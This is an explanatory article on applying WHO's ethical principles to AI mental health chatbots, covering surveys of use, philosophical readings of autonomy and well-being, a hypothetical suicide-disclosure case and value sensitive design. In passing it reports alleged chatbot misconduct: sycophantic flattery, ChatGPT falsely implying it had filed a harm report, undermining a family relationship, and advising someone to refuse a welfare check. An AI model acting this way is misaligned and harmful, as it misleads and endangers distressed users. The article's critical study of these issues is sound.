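# Building autonomy, well-being, inclusiveness and intelligibility into AI mental health systems

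## The four principles and the systems they apply to

An AI mental health system is any AI system that people use for mental health support, screening or treatment, whether or not its makers intended that use. The term covers therapy apps, software that screens for depression, tools that assist counsellors, and ChatGPT when someone uses it to talk through a panic attack.

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out six ethical principles for AI in health, four of which most directly concern the person seeking help. Autonomy is a person's ability to make informed decisions about their own life and care, free of manipulation. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for them, including but not limited to relief from symptoms. Inclusiveness means that all the groups who need a system have access to it, receive help of equal quality and have a say in its design. Intelligibility is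 how well the people concerned can understand what a system does, why it does it and what its limits are. Developers who build in these values from the earliest stages let them shape decisions made before anyone uses the system. Those decisions, and who makes them, depend on the kind of system.

### Kinds of system

In a scripted system, people write every possible reply in advance. Woebot, an app that launched in 2017 and closed in 2025, worked largely this way. Its writers turned exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment in which people learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts) into short passages of dialogue, and the software picked the next passage based on the user's answers. A scripted chatbot responds poorly to anything its writers did not foresee, but a clinician can read the whole script before anyone uses it.

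Most newer chatbots generate each reply anew using a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of a sentence across an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the numbers after each prediction until the program can produce fluent prose. People or other models then score the program's answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, the company places standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation, and the user does not normally see them. They may tell the model to play a role, avoid a subject, or give the number of a crisis line when somebody mentions suicide. A company can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon, whereas retraining takes far longer and costs far more.

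A purpose-built system is one that its maker offers for mental health use. One example is Ash, which runs on a language model. The American magazine Reason (2025), in an article against regulating such products as medical devices, describes Ash as relying on expert input and scientific evidence. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, is more cautious in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI chatbots and mental health. It reports that purpose-built chatbots learn from mental health data and therapeutic techniques "according to developers", and warns that these products, like any others built on a language model, can give confident answers that are wrong or that miss the person's circumstances.

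People also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for emotional support. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) puts personas such as Character.ai's "Trauma Therapist" in a separate group. In these, a thin layer of software instructs a general-purpose model to act as a therapist. Users have sent such personas hundreds of thousands of messages. Although their names and manner suggest a specialist, they have the same training as the general-purpose model.

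Other tools support professionals. Sonar, a coaching service for students, told TechInformed that a human coach sends every message, while AI assists the coach and flags possible danger based on keywords and topics. Screening and diagnostic tools also support professionals when a clinician reads the result and decides how to act on it. In such services, the principles apply to both the professional and the person being helped. A coach, for example, needs to know how far to trust a flag, and the student needs to know that software is reading the conversation.

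### The principles in WHO's guidance

An expert group convened by WHO agreed on the six principles by consensus. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, later reissued the guidance as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The experts define an ethical principle as "a statement of a duty or a responsibility", and they base the six on four older requirements that they regard as uncontroversial: avoid harming others, promote their well-being, treat them fairly, and respect their interest in making decisions about their own lives. In medicine these are known as non-maleficence, beneficence, justice and respect for autonomy, the four principles of biomedical ethics that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard. A footnote in the guidance traces them further back to the philosopher W. D. Ross and describes the scheme as highly influential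 but "not universally accepted as dispositive".

Autonomy, well-being and inclusiveness each clearly derive from a principle in that older list, but intelligibility does not. It is most likely among the six because the others depend on it. The experts describe respect for autonomy in terms of decisions made with "informed understanding", and nobody can make an informed decision about a system they do not understand.

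Under "Protect autonomy", the expert group asks that extending machine autonomy not undermine human autonomy. Humans should stay in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, and designers should build systems that help patients and providers make their own decisions. Clinicians should be able to override the machine. The principle also covers privacy, confidentiality and consent. Nobody should use AI to experiment on or manipulate people in a health-care system without their valid informed consent. Consent is valid only if people who refuse still receive essential services and no government or company offers inducements to agree.

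The second principle, "Promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest", begins with the duty not to cause mental or physical harm. Developers should meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy before release. After release, funders, developers and users have a continuing duty to measure whether the system works as designed and whether it harms particular individuals or groups. The experts also caution that a diagnosis or warning can do harm if the person has no affordable care to turn to. A depression screener could cause such harm in a district without therapists.

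The guidance's intelligibility principle calls for AI that is "intelligible or understandable to developers, users and regulators", and recommends achieving this through transparency and explainability. Transparency means publishing enough information, before and after design and deployment, for outsiders to debate and audit the system, including its assumptions, limitations and data properties. Explainability means giving explanations suited to each recipient's capacity to understand them. The experts concede that a fully explainable algorithm may be less accurate.

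Inclusiveness, as WHO uses the term, requires that a system be used as widely and equitably as is appropriate, irrespective of age, gender, income, ability or other characteristics. Developers should hire people of varied backgrounds, design and evaluate the product with the active participation of those it will affect, and allow for the languages, devices and network connections that people use. They should also check the data for bias. If a dataset contains too few members of a minority group, developers may need to include them at a higher rate than their share of the population so that the system works equally well for them.

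The two remaining principles concern institutions more than users. "Foster responsibility and accountability" requires that identifiable people answer for errors and that anyone harmed can obtain redress. "Promote artificial intelligence that is responsive and sustainable" means that institutions should keep checking whether a system meets the need it was meant for, withdraw it if it doesn't, and introduce only systems they can maintain.

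The expert group wrote before the release of ChatGPT and had hospitals, regulators and health ministries in mind. Human control has a clear meaning when a doctor can overrule a diagnostic program, but how the principles apply to a teenager using a chatbot with no doctor involved is open to dispute. WHO has since issued a companion volume on large multi-modal models, which handle images and other material as well as text. It is also titled *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* and devotes a chapter to the risks that developers of general-purpose models should address.

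### What the earliest stages include

WHO recommends that developers involve users and everyone else affected "from the early stages of AI development", and work with them to translate moral values into specific design requirements. An annex to the 2021 guidance lists questions for developers to settle at the design stage. The annex leaves the business model and how the system behaves largely implicit, but with these two added, its questions cover much of what a team decides before launch.

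The annex first asks developers to define the tool's intended uses, its expected outcomes, and when and where people should not use it. The intended use has legal weight in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat illness. According to the National Law Review, many manufacturers position their products as "general wellness" to avoid this regulation. A team that makes this choice in its first month also determines how much evidence of safety it will have to provide.

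WHO next asks for the intended users' location, main languages and digital skills. A company that plans for English-speaking adults with recent phones has excluded many people before it writes any software. The developer also has to know who appears in the training data and who is missing from it, and has to choose how much of the users' own conversations to keep. In the annex, WHO favours the more private option wherever there is a choice, and asks that any loss of privacy be a conscious decision.

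WHO's experts address the business model only indirectly, remarking that not-for-profit developers can hold to ethical principles more easily because they have no revenue targets to meet. This is especially relevant to mental health, because a company that earns from subscriptions or advertising gains when people use its product more often and for longer, while a person who recovers may need it less.

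Behaviour includes the system's tone, its readiness to disagree, and its response when someone mentions suicide. Writers specify all of this in a scripted system, but a language model's behaviour emerges from its training and standing instructions together, and is harder to specify. GAO's staff give the example of flattery, where chatbots tend to agree with users and reinforce their point of view. No single setting turns this tendency off, so companies have to adjust reward signals (the scores used in training), system prompts and other settings.

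Finally, someone chooses how to measure success. A team that reports daily users to its managers will tend to build whatever raises that number, while one that tracks symptoms, sleep or contact with friends may learn that a popular feature doesn't help. WHO also tells developers to reassess risks at every later stage, so a company that considered values early must still monitor what happens after release. But by then it has to make corrections within the limits of the data, customers and income that its first choices brought.

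### When the early choices belong to someone else

Developers of general-purpose chatbots chose training data, scoring methods and measures of success for a product that also writes computer code and suggests recipes. For the most part, they neither designed nor tested it for mental health. When a start-up later writes standing instructions that turn such a model into a supportive counsellor, another company has already completed the earliest stage of development. The start-up can select a model, instruct it, filter its replies and test the result, but it had no say in which text the model first learned from or which answers earned high scores.

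Some model developers have since added protections to chatbots already in use. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to guide users to real-world support and to calm potentially dangerous situations, according to Law360. Reason reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has partnered with the crisis-support company ThroughLine on sensitive conversations. GAO staff note that some developers added guardrails after their chatbots were linked to self-harm, and that experts doubt whether all of these guardrails work.

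Regulators who sort products by intended purpose can miss the most widely used ones. When the FDA's advisory committee on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, it dealt with devices intended for mental health conditions. Its chairperson, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, according to the FDA's summary (2025). The research institute Data & Society objected to this distinction. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their makers intend. As of November 2026 the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, purpose-built or general.

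### How many people use AI for mental health

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health advice range from about one in eight to more than half, largely because researchers ask different groups different questions. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) announced the first nationally representative figure for young Americans, with the highest use at ages 18 to 21. GAO reports that in 2025 nearly one-fifth of those aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed the same age group in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. If the samples are comparable, use among young people is growing fast.

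The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of adults have sought mental health advice from a chatbot. A December 2025 George Mason University survey, summarised in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, found that 53.6% used AI to manage "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", with about 15% doing so every day. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the survey's 507 participants imply a margin of error of only four or five percentage points. The difference is probably due to the survey's wording, which covers far more than asking for advice.

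*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study limited to adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them used it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among those in severe psychological distress, almost half did, so the users most likely to bring a mental health problem to a chatbot include those a bad answer could hurt most.

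The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the demand partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers, gaps in insurance, and the technology's low cost and easy access. Enthusiasm seems to explain little of it. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 36% of 3,488 US adults surveyed said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, 17% said they do more to help, and a third were unsure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, were the most likely to see harm. Research cannot yet settle whether chatbots help or hurt. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, points out in a report on AI chatbots that much of what is known comes from short-term studies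 or companies' own disclosures.

### The January 2026 workshop

The Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a WHO collaborating centre at Delft University of Technology, held an online workshop on 29 January 2026 with WHO's support. About 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and public policy took part. Their three recommendations appear in WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) and, with somewhat different wording, in TU Delft's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026).

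The participants first asked governments, health systems and industry to recognise the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern (a "risk" in the Delft account) and to respond across all generative AI products, including those with no stated mental health purpose. A developer could then no longer escape responsibility by pointing to a product's intended use.

They also want mental health included in impact assessments and monitoring. The Delft account lists effects to monitor at three levels: conditions that influence health, such as social connectedness; short-term measures, such as depressive symptoms and proper referral in a crisis; and long-term effects, such as emotional dependence on the system. One participant, Claudi Bockting, a professor of clinical psychology at the University of Amsterdam, called for independent funding to test how generative AI chatbots affect mental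 health worldwide.

The two accounts of the third recommendation, on co-design, differ. WHO describes designing tools with mental health experts and people with lived experience, including young people, and tailoring the tools to culture and language. Delft stresses links between therapists and AI in its heading, but in the text below it also calls for consulting the same groups. The difference matters because a company could consult users at length and still build a chatbot that doesn't connect them with human help. Caroline Figueroa, a physician and researcher at Delft who helped organise the workshop, said the field still urgently needs a framework for referring people in crisis, agreement on how to measure whether these tools harm or help the young, and clarity about who is accountable.

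## What the principles mean for a person in distress

A framework for referring people in crisis has to cover the person who does not want a referral. WHO's four principles do not settle that case, because each can be read in several ways, and two readings of the same principle can call for opposite behaviour from a chatbot. Philosophers, psychologists and clinicians worked out most of these readings before anyone offered a chatbot as a therapist, but ethicists writing about chatbots have drawn on some parts of that work more than others. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on chatbots in the role of therapist. Of these, 62 discussed privacy, 52 safety and only 12 autonomy.

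### Autonomy

Autonomy in its most minimal sense is freedom from interference. The philosopher Uma Narayan, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, counts a choice as autonomous if a "normal adult" makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion. This definition suits Narayan's aim of limiting the state's grounds for interfering in people's lives, but it is less useful to someone in distress. Sarah Buss, who also defends a minimal view, lists intense pain, fear, anxiety, fatigue and depression among the conditions that can impair self-government. If severe enough, the same states that lead people to open a chatbot at night would weaken their claim to freedom from interference.

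Under the doctrine of informed consent in medical ethics, a patient's agreement is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, has received the relevant information, understands it, and chooses voluntarily (*Decision-Making Capacity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Risks of digitalization in mental health care* (Volpe, Ramalho and Gaebel, 2025) notes that mental health apps often present long, opaque terms of service that patients may not fully understand. A patient who receives this information but doesn't understand it has not given valid consent. It is also doubtful that people choose an app voluntarily when they use it only because no therapist is available.

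To consent, a person needs decision-making capacity, which means they must be able to understand the facts, appreciate that those facts apply to them, reason about the consequences, and express a choice. Clinicians assess capacity for a specific decision at a specific time. Neither a psychiatric diagnosis nor an unusual choice removes it by itself. If an unusual choice did, doctors could overrule anyone who disagreed with them.

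Two disputes about capacity matter for mental health. The first is about depression. In several studies, depressed patients did about as well as comparison groups on a standard assessment of the four abilities, but critics reply that people who have stopped caring about their own lives can understand a risk perfectly and still give it no weight. The second is about whether riskier decisions should require more capacity. Some philosophers would set a higher threshold for refusing a safe, life-saving treatment than for accepting it, because a mistaken refusal does much more harm. Opponents object that higher stakes do not reduce a person's ability. A student who makes nine good omelettes out of ten is just as good a cook on the day of an entrance exam. Defenders can accept this, because the higher threshold is meant to protect people rather than measure their ability.

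Feminist philosophers have developed a relational reading of autonomy, in which people gain the ability to run their own lives through relationships and can also lose it through them. Some count outside conditions, such as having enough worthwhile options, as part of autonomy itself. These philosophers also disagree about adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have unconsciously reduced to fit what they can get. A lonely user who claims to prefer a chatbot to people may have such a preference. Marilyn Friedman would accept it as the user's own if it matched what they cared about on reflection. Paul Benson doubts that reflection is enough when a person has absorbed the underlying belief too deeply to question it.

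The relational reading covers harms that the thin one misses. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* warned in 2023 that round-the-clock chatbots could make seeking help a solitary activity. Bélisle-Pipon, who co-wrote that article, returns to the argument in *Fatal deception* (2026), which discusses seven lawsuits against OpenAI. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT recast a father's loving texts to his son as manipulation. No court had ruled on the claims when *Fatal deception* appeared. If the allegation is true, the son lost some of the support that his ability to decide for himself depended on, even though nobody coerced him.

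Self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, holds that people do well when three needs are met. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (2025) summarises these as autonomy (acting willingly), competence (feeling capable and effective) and relatedness (feeling meaningfully connected to others). Autonomy in this sense is compatible with relying on other people. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) applies the theory to technology for disabled people and finds that many devices meant to provide autonomy left users acting to satisfy clinicians, insurers or institutions. Some users gained self-reliance but ended up isolated.

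Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, use the three needs to sort Reddit discussions about chatbots. They place companionship under relatedness, coping advice under competence, and questions of faith and meaning under autonomy. Faith and meaning fit autonomy only loosely, since people can think about the meaning of life without gaining any control over their own lives. On relatedness, Shivam (2026), in *Relationship-Centered Care*, fears that chatbots designed to bond with patients create an "appearance of connection" that may displace human relationships. If so, a product could score highly on a questionnaire asking whether users feel connected while causing them to lose friends.

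Autonomy may also be part of how treatment works. *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* describes it as a mechanism of change in cognitive behavioural therapy, and warns that attachment to a chatbot can leave users open to manipulation, for example into buying things. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that most current assistants fall short by treating autonomy as deference, doing what the user asks unless a safety rule applies. They prefer supported agency, in which the user stays in control but the assistant may disagree, ask for reasons or point out trade-offs. They would let users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. But a role chosen at the start can become the wrong one as the conversation continues. They also describe conversations that began as enthusiastic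 collaboration and continued in that style after the user reported lost sleep and mounting distress.

### Well-being

Clinicians often measure well-being by relief from symptoms. This relief is easy to count and matters a great deal to people with symptoms, but it is only part of well-being. Someone's score on a depression questionnaire can improve while they remain friendless or out of work. Satisfaction is broader in that users can be satisfied with anything, but it reflects how a conversation felt at the time. Anderson and colleagues point out that a trained therapist does not accept every story a client brings, and they trace chatbots' flattery to training on what users prefer in the moment.

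The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reviews three main theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you valued, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, and many people agree, which suggests that they want real achievements and friendships as well as the feeling of having them. Hedonists reply that we may enjoy life more if we care about such things for their own sake, so our reluctance to plug in doesn't disprove hedonism.

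Desire theorists say that a life goes well when people get what they want. The simplest version of this theory fails when a furious adolescent briefly wants to die to punish his mother. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime also fails, as Derek Parfit showed with an imaginary drug that is free and always available, gives no pleasure, and creates a strong craving every morning. Each dose satisfies a desire, so an addict's life would have a very high total, though hardly anyone would choose it. Desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if fully informed.

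On the third view, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them at the moment. Flourishing, in the Aristotelian tradition, is a version of this. Critics find the view elitist. It doesn't justify overruling patients, although in mental health it can sound as if it does. One can believe that friendship is good for somebody and still have no right to force it on them. Anderson and colleagues apply similar limits to chatbots by proposing an opt-in mode for long-term well-being, with stated aims, reasons for any disagreement and a way for users to override it.

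Engagement is none of these. It is an amount of behaviour, counted in messages, minutes or return visits, and people may come back because they are better, because they are worse, or out of habit. Although people who keep using a product presumably want to, Parfit's drug shows why getting what one wants isn't enough. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found something similar in randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which models were adjusted internally to seek relationships with users more or less strongly. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking models became less enjoyable while users' intentions to seek AI companionship grew. Use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained companion use to lower later well-being.

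Tracking engagement still has some value, because nobody benefits from a course of exercises they abandon on the second day. Usage figures can show whether people received the help on offer, but finding out whether it did them any good requires a separate measure.

### Inclusiveness

Access is only part of inclusiveness, because a chatbot that everybody can open may help some people much less than others. Volpe and colleagues distinguish equality, where everyone gets the same resources, from equity, where people get the support they each need to reach the same outcome. For example, an older person with little experience of smartphones may need somebody to sit with them for the first session. Companies develop most of these products in Western countries, so the standard questions may also miss how people elsewhere express distress. In one interview study, a user outside the United States said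 the chatbot felt like someone in California. Rahsepar Meadi reports that some commercial chatbots offer immediate support from a professional, but usually for a fee, which leaves poorer users with only the software.

*AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* agrees with WHO that the people a system affects should help to develop it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) goes further by proposing collective consent, in which communities vet AI systems before use. It draws on the bioethicist Behrens, who would replace respect for autonomy with "respect for persons", arguing that people live embedded in communities. Collective consent could protect a group from a product designed without it in mind. It suits mental health less well, because some people turn to a chatbot to keep a problem from their community, and the community's approval cannot replace their own consent.

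### Intelligibility

WHO uses "transparency" to refer to what a company publishes about its system. Explaining an output is a narrower task, such as telling a user why the chatbot suggested a breathing exercise or suddenly displayed a crisis number. Neither guarantees that the user will understand. Researchers have mostly designed explanations for developers and clinicians, and a survey by Suh and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability tested whether people could understand the explanations.

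*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for putting the user's understanding first. It argues that severe distress calls for a higher standard of intelligibility than ordinary chatbot use. The argument begins with how people come to use chatbots for support. A therapist normally opens by explaining what the sessions will involve, where confidentiality ends and what the client can do if dissatisfied. Chatbot users largely go without this introduction, which psychologists call role induction. In one interview study, no participant had first used a chatbot for mental health, and several had started with programming help. Other researchers found people turning to chatbots in moments of intense distress, when they could find or afford nothing else.

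Distress changes how people take in what they read. Pendse and colleagues cite clinical research in which distressed people perceive more threats, interpret neutral information as negative or as being about themselves, have more trouble thinking through new information, and draw conclusions from little evidence. Acute distress may also make people more likely to accept a statement as fact and act on it, especially if it seems to come from an authority. Many users see chatbots as authorities. One interviewee called ChatGPT's advice "pure science", and a woman reportedly stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she was not schizophrenic.

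In cognitive therapy, people learn to reinterpret situations that upset them, and in narrative therapy they retell the events of their lives in a way they can better live with. The client does the interpreting in both, so Pendse and colleagues avoid the term "explainability", which suggests an authority handing down an answer. They propose "reflective interpretability" instead. It requires that users can make sense of how outputs came about, that they know the fixed limits of the support and what triggers those limits, and that the product encourages them to interpret outputs in ways that serve their long-term well-being. The third requirement goes well beyond intelligibility as WHO's experts describe it. It also blurs the line between intelligibility and well-being, since a user could understand a chatbot completely and still interpret its advice in ways that don't serve their well-being.

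They make four proposals, each adapted from an existing practice in mental health care:

- **Role induction.** When a conversation turns to mental health, the chatbot describes the role it can play, how it produces its replies and what it cannot help with, then asks what kind of support the user wants. The software keeps the answers in the system prompt, so that they guide the rest of the conversation.
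- **Advance directives.** In crisis care, these are documents in which people set out how they want others to treat them if they become unwell. Chatbot users could describe their own warning signs and name the help they would accept, such as a reality check or a nudge to call a particular friend. Taking part would be optional.
- **Graded intervention.** Psychiatrists adjust a drug and its dose according to what the patient reports. In the same way, a chatbot could keep asking which approaches help, within preset safety limits, and show how the conversation might have gone under another school of therapy. Users already experiment with prompts to find this out, and run into refusals that nobody has explained to them.
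- **Recourse.** Patients in some systems can appeal against an insurer's decision. Chatbot users could report a harmful conversation to a team that investigates and tells them what went wrong. One man who tried to report such an experience to OpenAI found that ChatGPT had made it seem as if it had filed a report for him, when it had not.

Pendse and colleagues raise the main worries about their own principles. People like chatbots because they can just start typing, and any added step may put someone off seeking help. Extra information can also make a reply look better founded than it is, so users question it less. Some products display the text a model generates while working towards an answer, and a line such as "my next step is to persuade the user to shift their beliefs" could leave a person feeling manipulated. Pendse and colleagues propose pacing the information and testing each feature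 with two existing questionnaires, one measuring whether users feel more in control of their care and the other whether they remain willing to use the support.

That answer deals with burden better than it deals with a difficulty in the argument itself. If distress makes new information harder to think over, then a message about training data, followed by an invitation to reflect, depends on an ability that distress has temporarily weakened. The first two proposals would work best before a crisis, yet by the paper's own evidence many people arrive in the middle of one. Two plain sentences about who can see their messages would probably help these people more than a full introduction. The argument shows that distressed users need more protection from misunderstanding, but it gives much weaker support for telling them more.

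### A disclosure at night

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who is 24, has used a purpose-built app for three weeks to help her sleep. At two in the morning she writes that she has been thinking about killing herself, and asks the app to tell nobody. She has not said whether she is in immediate danger. The company could show her a crisis line number, connect her to a trained person, message the sister she named as a contact when she signed up, or call emergency services.

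| Principle | Reading | What the app would do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Freedom from interference | Keep the secret, offer the crisis line and leave the decision to her |
| | Informed consent | Whatever she agreed to at sign-up, provided she understood it |
| | Decision-making capacity | Respect the request if she is able to make this decision, perhaps with a higher threshold if the danger is great |
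| | Relational autonomy | Ask whom she is afraid of telling, and help her reach someone she trusts |
| | Self-determination theory | Offer several kinds of help and let her pick one she is willing to use |
| Well-being | Symptom relief | Calm her and help her through the night |
| | Satisfaction | Agree to the request, because a refusal would upset her |
| | Getting what she wants | Agree, if only tonight's wishes count; perhaps refuse, if her wishes for her whole life do |
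| | Flourishing | Bring in another person, even if she is angry about it |
| Inclusiveness | Access | Offer help that is free and open at that hour where she lives |
| | Equal quality | Recognise danger in her way of speaking as reliably as in anyone else's |
| | Participation | Follow a rule that people who have lived through such crises helped to write |
| Intelligibility | Transparency | Follow a published policy on when the company alerts others |
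| | Explanation of an output | Tell her why it is asking about her safety |
| | Understanding | Make sure she knows who can read her messages and what might follow |

Most of these readings allow the same first few replies. The app can ask Ruth directly whether she is in danger now, offer to connect her with a person, and ask what she means by "nobody". She may be afraid of a police visit, or of her mother finding out, but willing to talk to a stranger on a crisis line. The app would have a reason to skip these questions only if it were designed to please her.

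The readings lead to different actions if Ruth is in immediate danger and refuses every offer of help. Someone who puts freedom from interference first would leave her alone, while someone who puts her life as a whole first would contact somebody. Assessing her capacity might settle which to follow, but clinicians are supposed to assess capacity under the most favourable conditions, and a text conversation at two in the morning is close to the least favourable. It would be safer for a trained person to make the judgment, but that person would have to read the conversation, and Ruth asked that nobody be told. An app with human review cannot honestly grant that request as she phrased it, and should have made this clear before she confided in it.

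Ruth's expectations may depend on how the app has presented itself. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that people judge behaviour by the relationship it belongs to, so conduct that is proper between friends may be improper between colleagues. If the app has chatted with Ruth like a friend for three weeks, she may come to expect a friend's discretion. If it then acts like a clinic, she may feel betrayed, even though the policy was already on the company's website.

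Protecting a person's well-being now can also harm it later. A call to the emergency services might save Ruth's life tonight, but she might learn from it never to mention suicidal thoughts again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that forced treatment can make a patient who will need care in future lose trust in doctors. Users in the interview studies that Pendse and colleagues cite felt shocked and rejected when automatic safety measures cut them off, and some found ways around the measures. The same alert can also carry different risks for different people. Ruth's sister may be kind, but another user may be afraid of their emergency contact, so a single rule would not protect everyone equally.

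Intelligibility and safety conflict over how much a company should reveal about its alerts. If the company explains exactly what triggers an alert, a user who wants to avoid one knows what to leave out. If it stays vague, Ruth cannot know what she risks by being honest. The lawsuits that Bélisle-Pipon discusses include allegations on both sides of this problem. According to one complaint, a man asked ChatGPT what would trigger a human review, relied on the answer, and died after no one intervened. In another, ChatGPT allegedly advised a woman to turn away a police welfare check. Whatever the courts decide, under any reading of intelligibility a chatbot must not promise secrecy or rescue that the company does not provide.

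An advance directive would narrow the conflict. Ruth could have agreed in advance, while calm, that the app may message her sister if Ruth was ever in immediate danger. But she has now changed her mind, and somebody has to choose which decision to honour. Directives usually take effect when a person loses capacity, which is hard to establish here. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that what people with dementia value now can still outweigh what they once wrote down. Her argument is at least a reason not to treat an old form as final. A person who opened the app for the first time tonight would also have no directive to consult.

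### Can principles guide design?

Fifteen readings of four principles may seem to show that principles are too vague to build with. Brent Mittelstadt made a well-known objection along these lines in 2019, arguing that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Bleher and Braun, 2023) summarises his argument as saying that ethical engineering also needs proven methods, common aims, a professional history, robust law and ways to hold professionals to account. Medicine largely has these. A therapist in Ruth's case would have training, colleagues to consult and a licensing board to answer to, whereas a software team may be working towards a launch date with only a list of values to guide it.

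The objection is right that principles are not enough on their own, but they still rule some things out. An app that lies to Ruth about who can read her messages violates intelligibility, however that principle is interpreted. If a team treats her hours of use as proof of well-being, the principles alone are enough to show the mistake.

Bleher and Braun examine three ways of putting principles into practice and find a weakness in each. In embedded ethics, ethicists join the development team and discuss problems as they come up. They could help engineers think through the alert rule in Ruth's app, but the approach has no settled criteria for a good judgment, and a company that wants growth may ignore the ethicists. Ethically aligned approaches start from agreed principles and give developers tools for applying them, but they lack a theory for deciding between competing principles, which is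 the hardest part of Ruth's case. Value sensitive design turns the values of the people a technology affects into design requirements. Its weakness is governance, because nothing obliges the company to keep even an excellent rule that patients and families have agreed on.

They suggest adding what each approach lacks. Developers should attend to emotions and to people's experience of being disregarded, state the moral theory they use to rank principles, and consider who has power over the outcome. For Ruth's app, stating the moral theory would do the most immediate good, because outsiders could then dispute the company's reasons for putting life above secrecy, or the reverse.

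Care ethics is a more radical alternative. Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, who developed it in the 1980s, started with the needs of a particular person and the responsibilities of those close to them, and were wary of settling moral questions by general rules. Feminist accounts of relational autonomy also value care and interdependence. A carer would want to know what had happened to Ruth that day and who could be with her in the morning, and would stay in touch afterwards. Care ethics therefore corrects a fault in the debate about alerts, which tends to treat the problem as over once somebody has sent one.

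Care also requires someone who cares, and Bélisle-Pipon points out that the bond between user and chatbot is one-sided and that the chatbot has no duty to protect anyone. If care ethics applies to Ruth's app, the responsibility for care therefore falls on the company's staff, the crisis worker who answers, and perhaps her sister. Care ethics can't replace rules altogether, because the company has to decide in advance what its software will do for thousands of people it has never met. It is more useful as a guide to what those rules should provide for, including the days after the crisis.

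### What argument cannot settle

Conceptual work can show that a threshold for overriding Ruth's request balances her freedom against her protection. People with the standing to decide should set that threshold, and it isn't obvious that a philosopher or a product manager has that standing. Other open questions are factual, such as whether a frank statement about the limits of secrecy stops people from disclosing suicidal thoughts or makes them more willing to trust the app, and whether Ruth would remember the statement three weeks later. Pendse and colleagues proposed their four measures without testing them, so nobody yet knows whether the measures help people in distress or merely delay them.

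Error rates matter just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 users write messages like Ruth's and 100 of them are in immediate danger. A detector that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900 produces 90 justified alerts and 990 false ones, so eleven out of every twelve alerts would breach confidentiality unnecessarily. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, there would be 99 false alerts, slightly more than half the total, and a policy of contacting someone would be much easier to defend.

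## Design studies that turn principles into requirements

Once someone decides how many false alerts Ruth's app may raise, an engineer needs that limit as a number to build to and test against. Value sensitive design is a widely used method for turning a value such as autonomy into a number or rule of this kind. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed it from the 1990s, on the view that no technology is neutral between values. They define a value as something important to people in their lives, especially something with moral weight. Their starting list of 13 values includes privacy, autonomy, informed consent, freedom from bias and universal usability.

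### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design involves conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, note that a team can run these one after another, in parallel or in repeated rounds.

In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the product affects, which values are at stake for them, what those values mean and where they may conflict. Some of the people affected never use the product, such as the sister Ruth named as her contact. In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys or observation to learn how these people understand the values and which ones matter most to them. In the technical investigation, the team examines how existing products' features support or hinder the values, and designs features that support them better.

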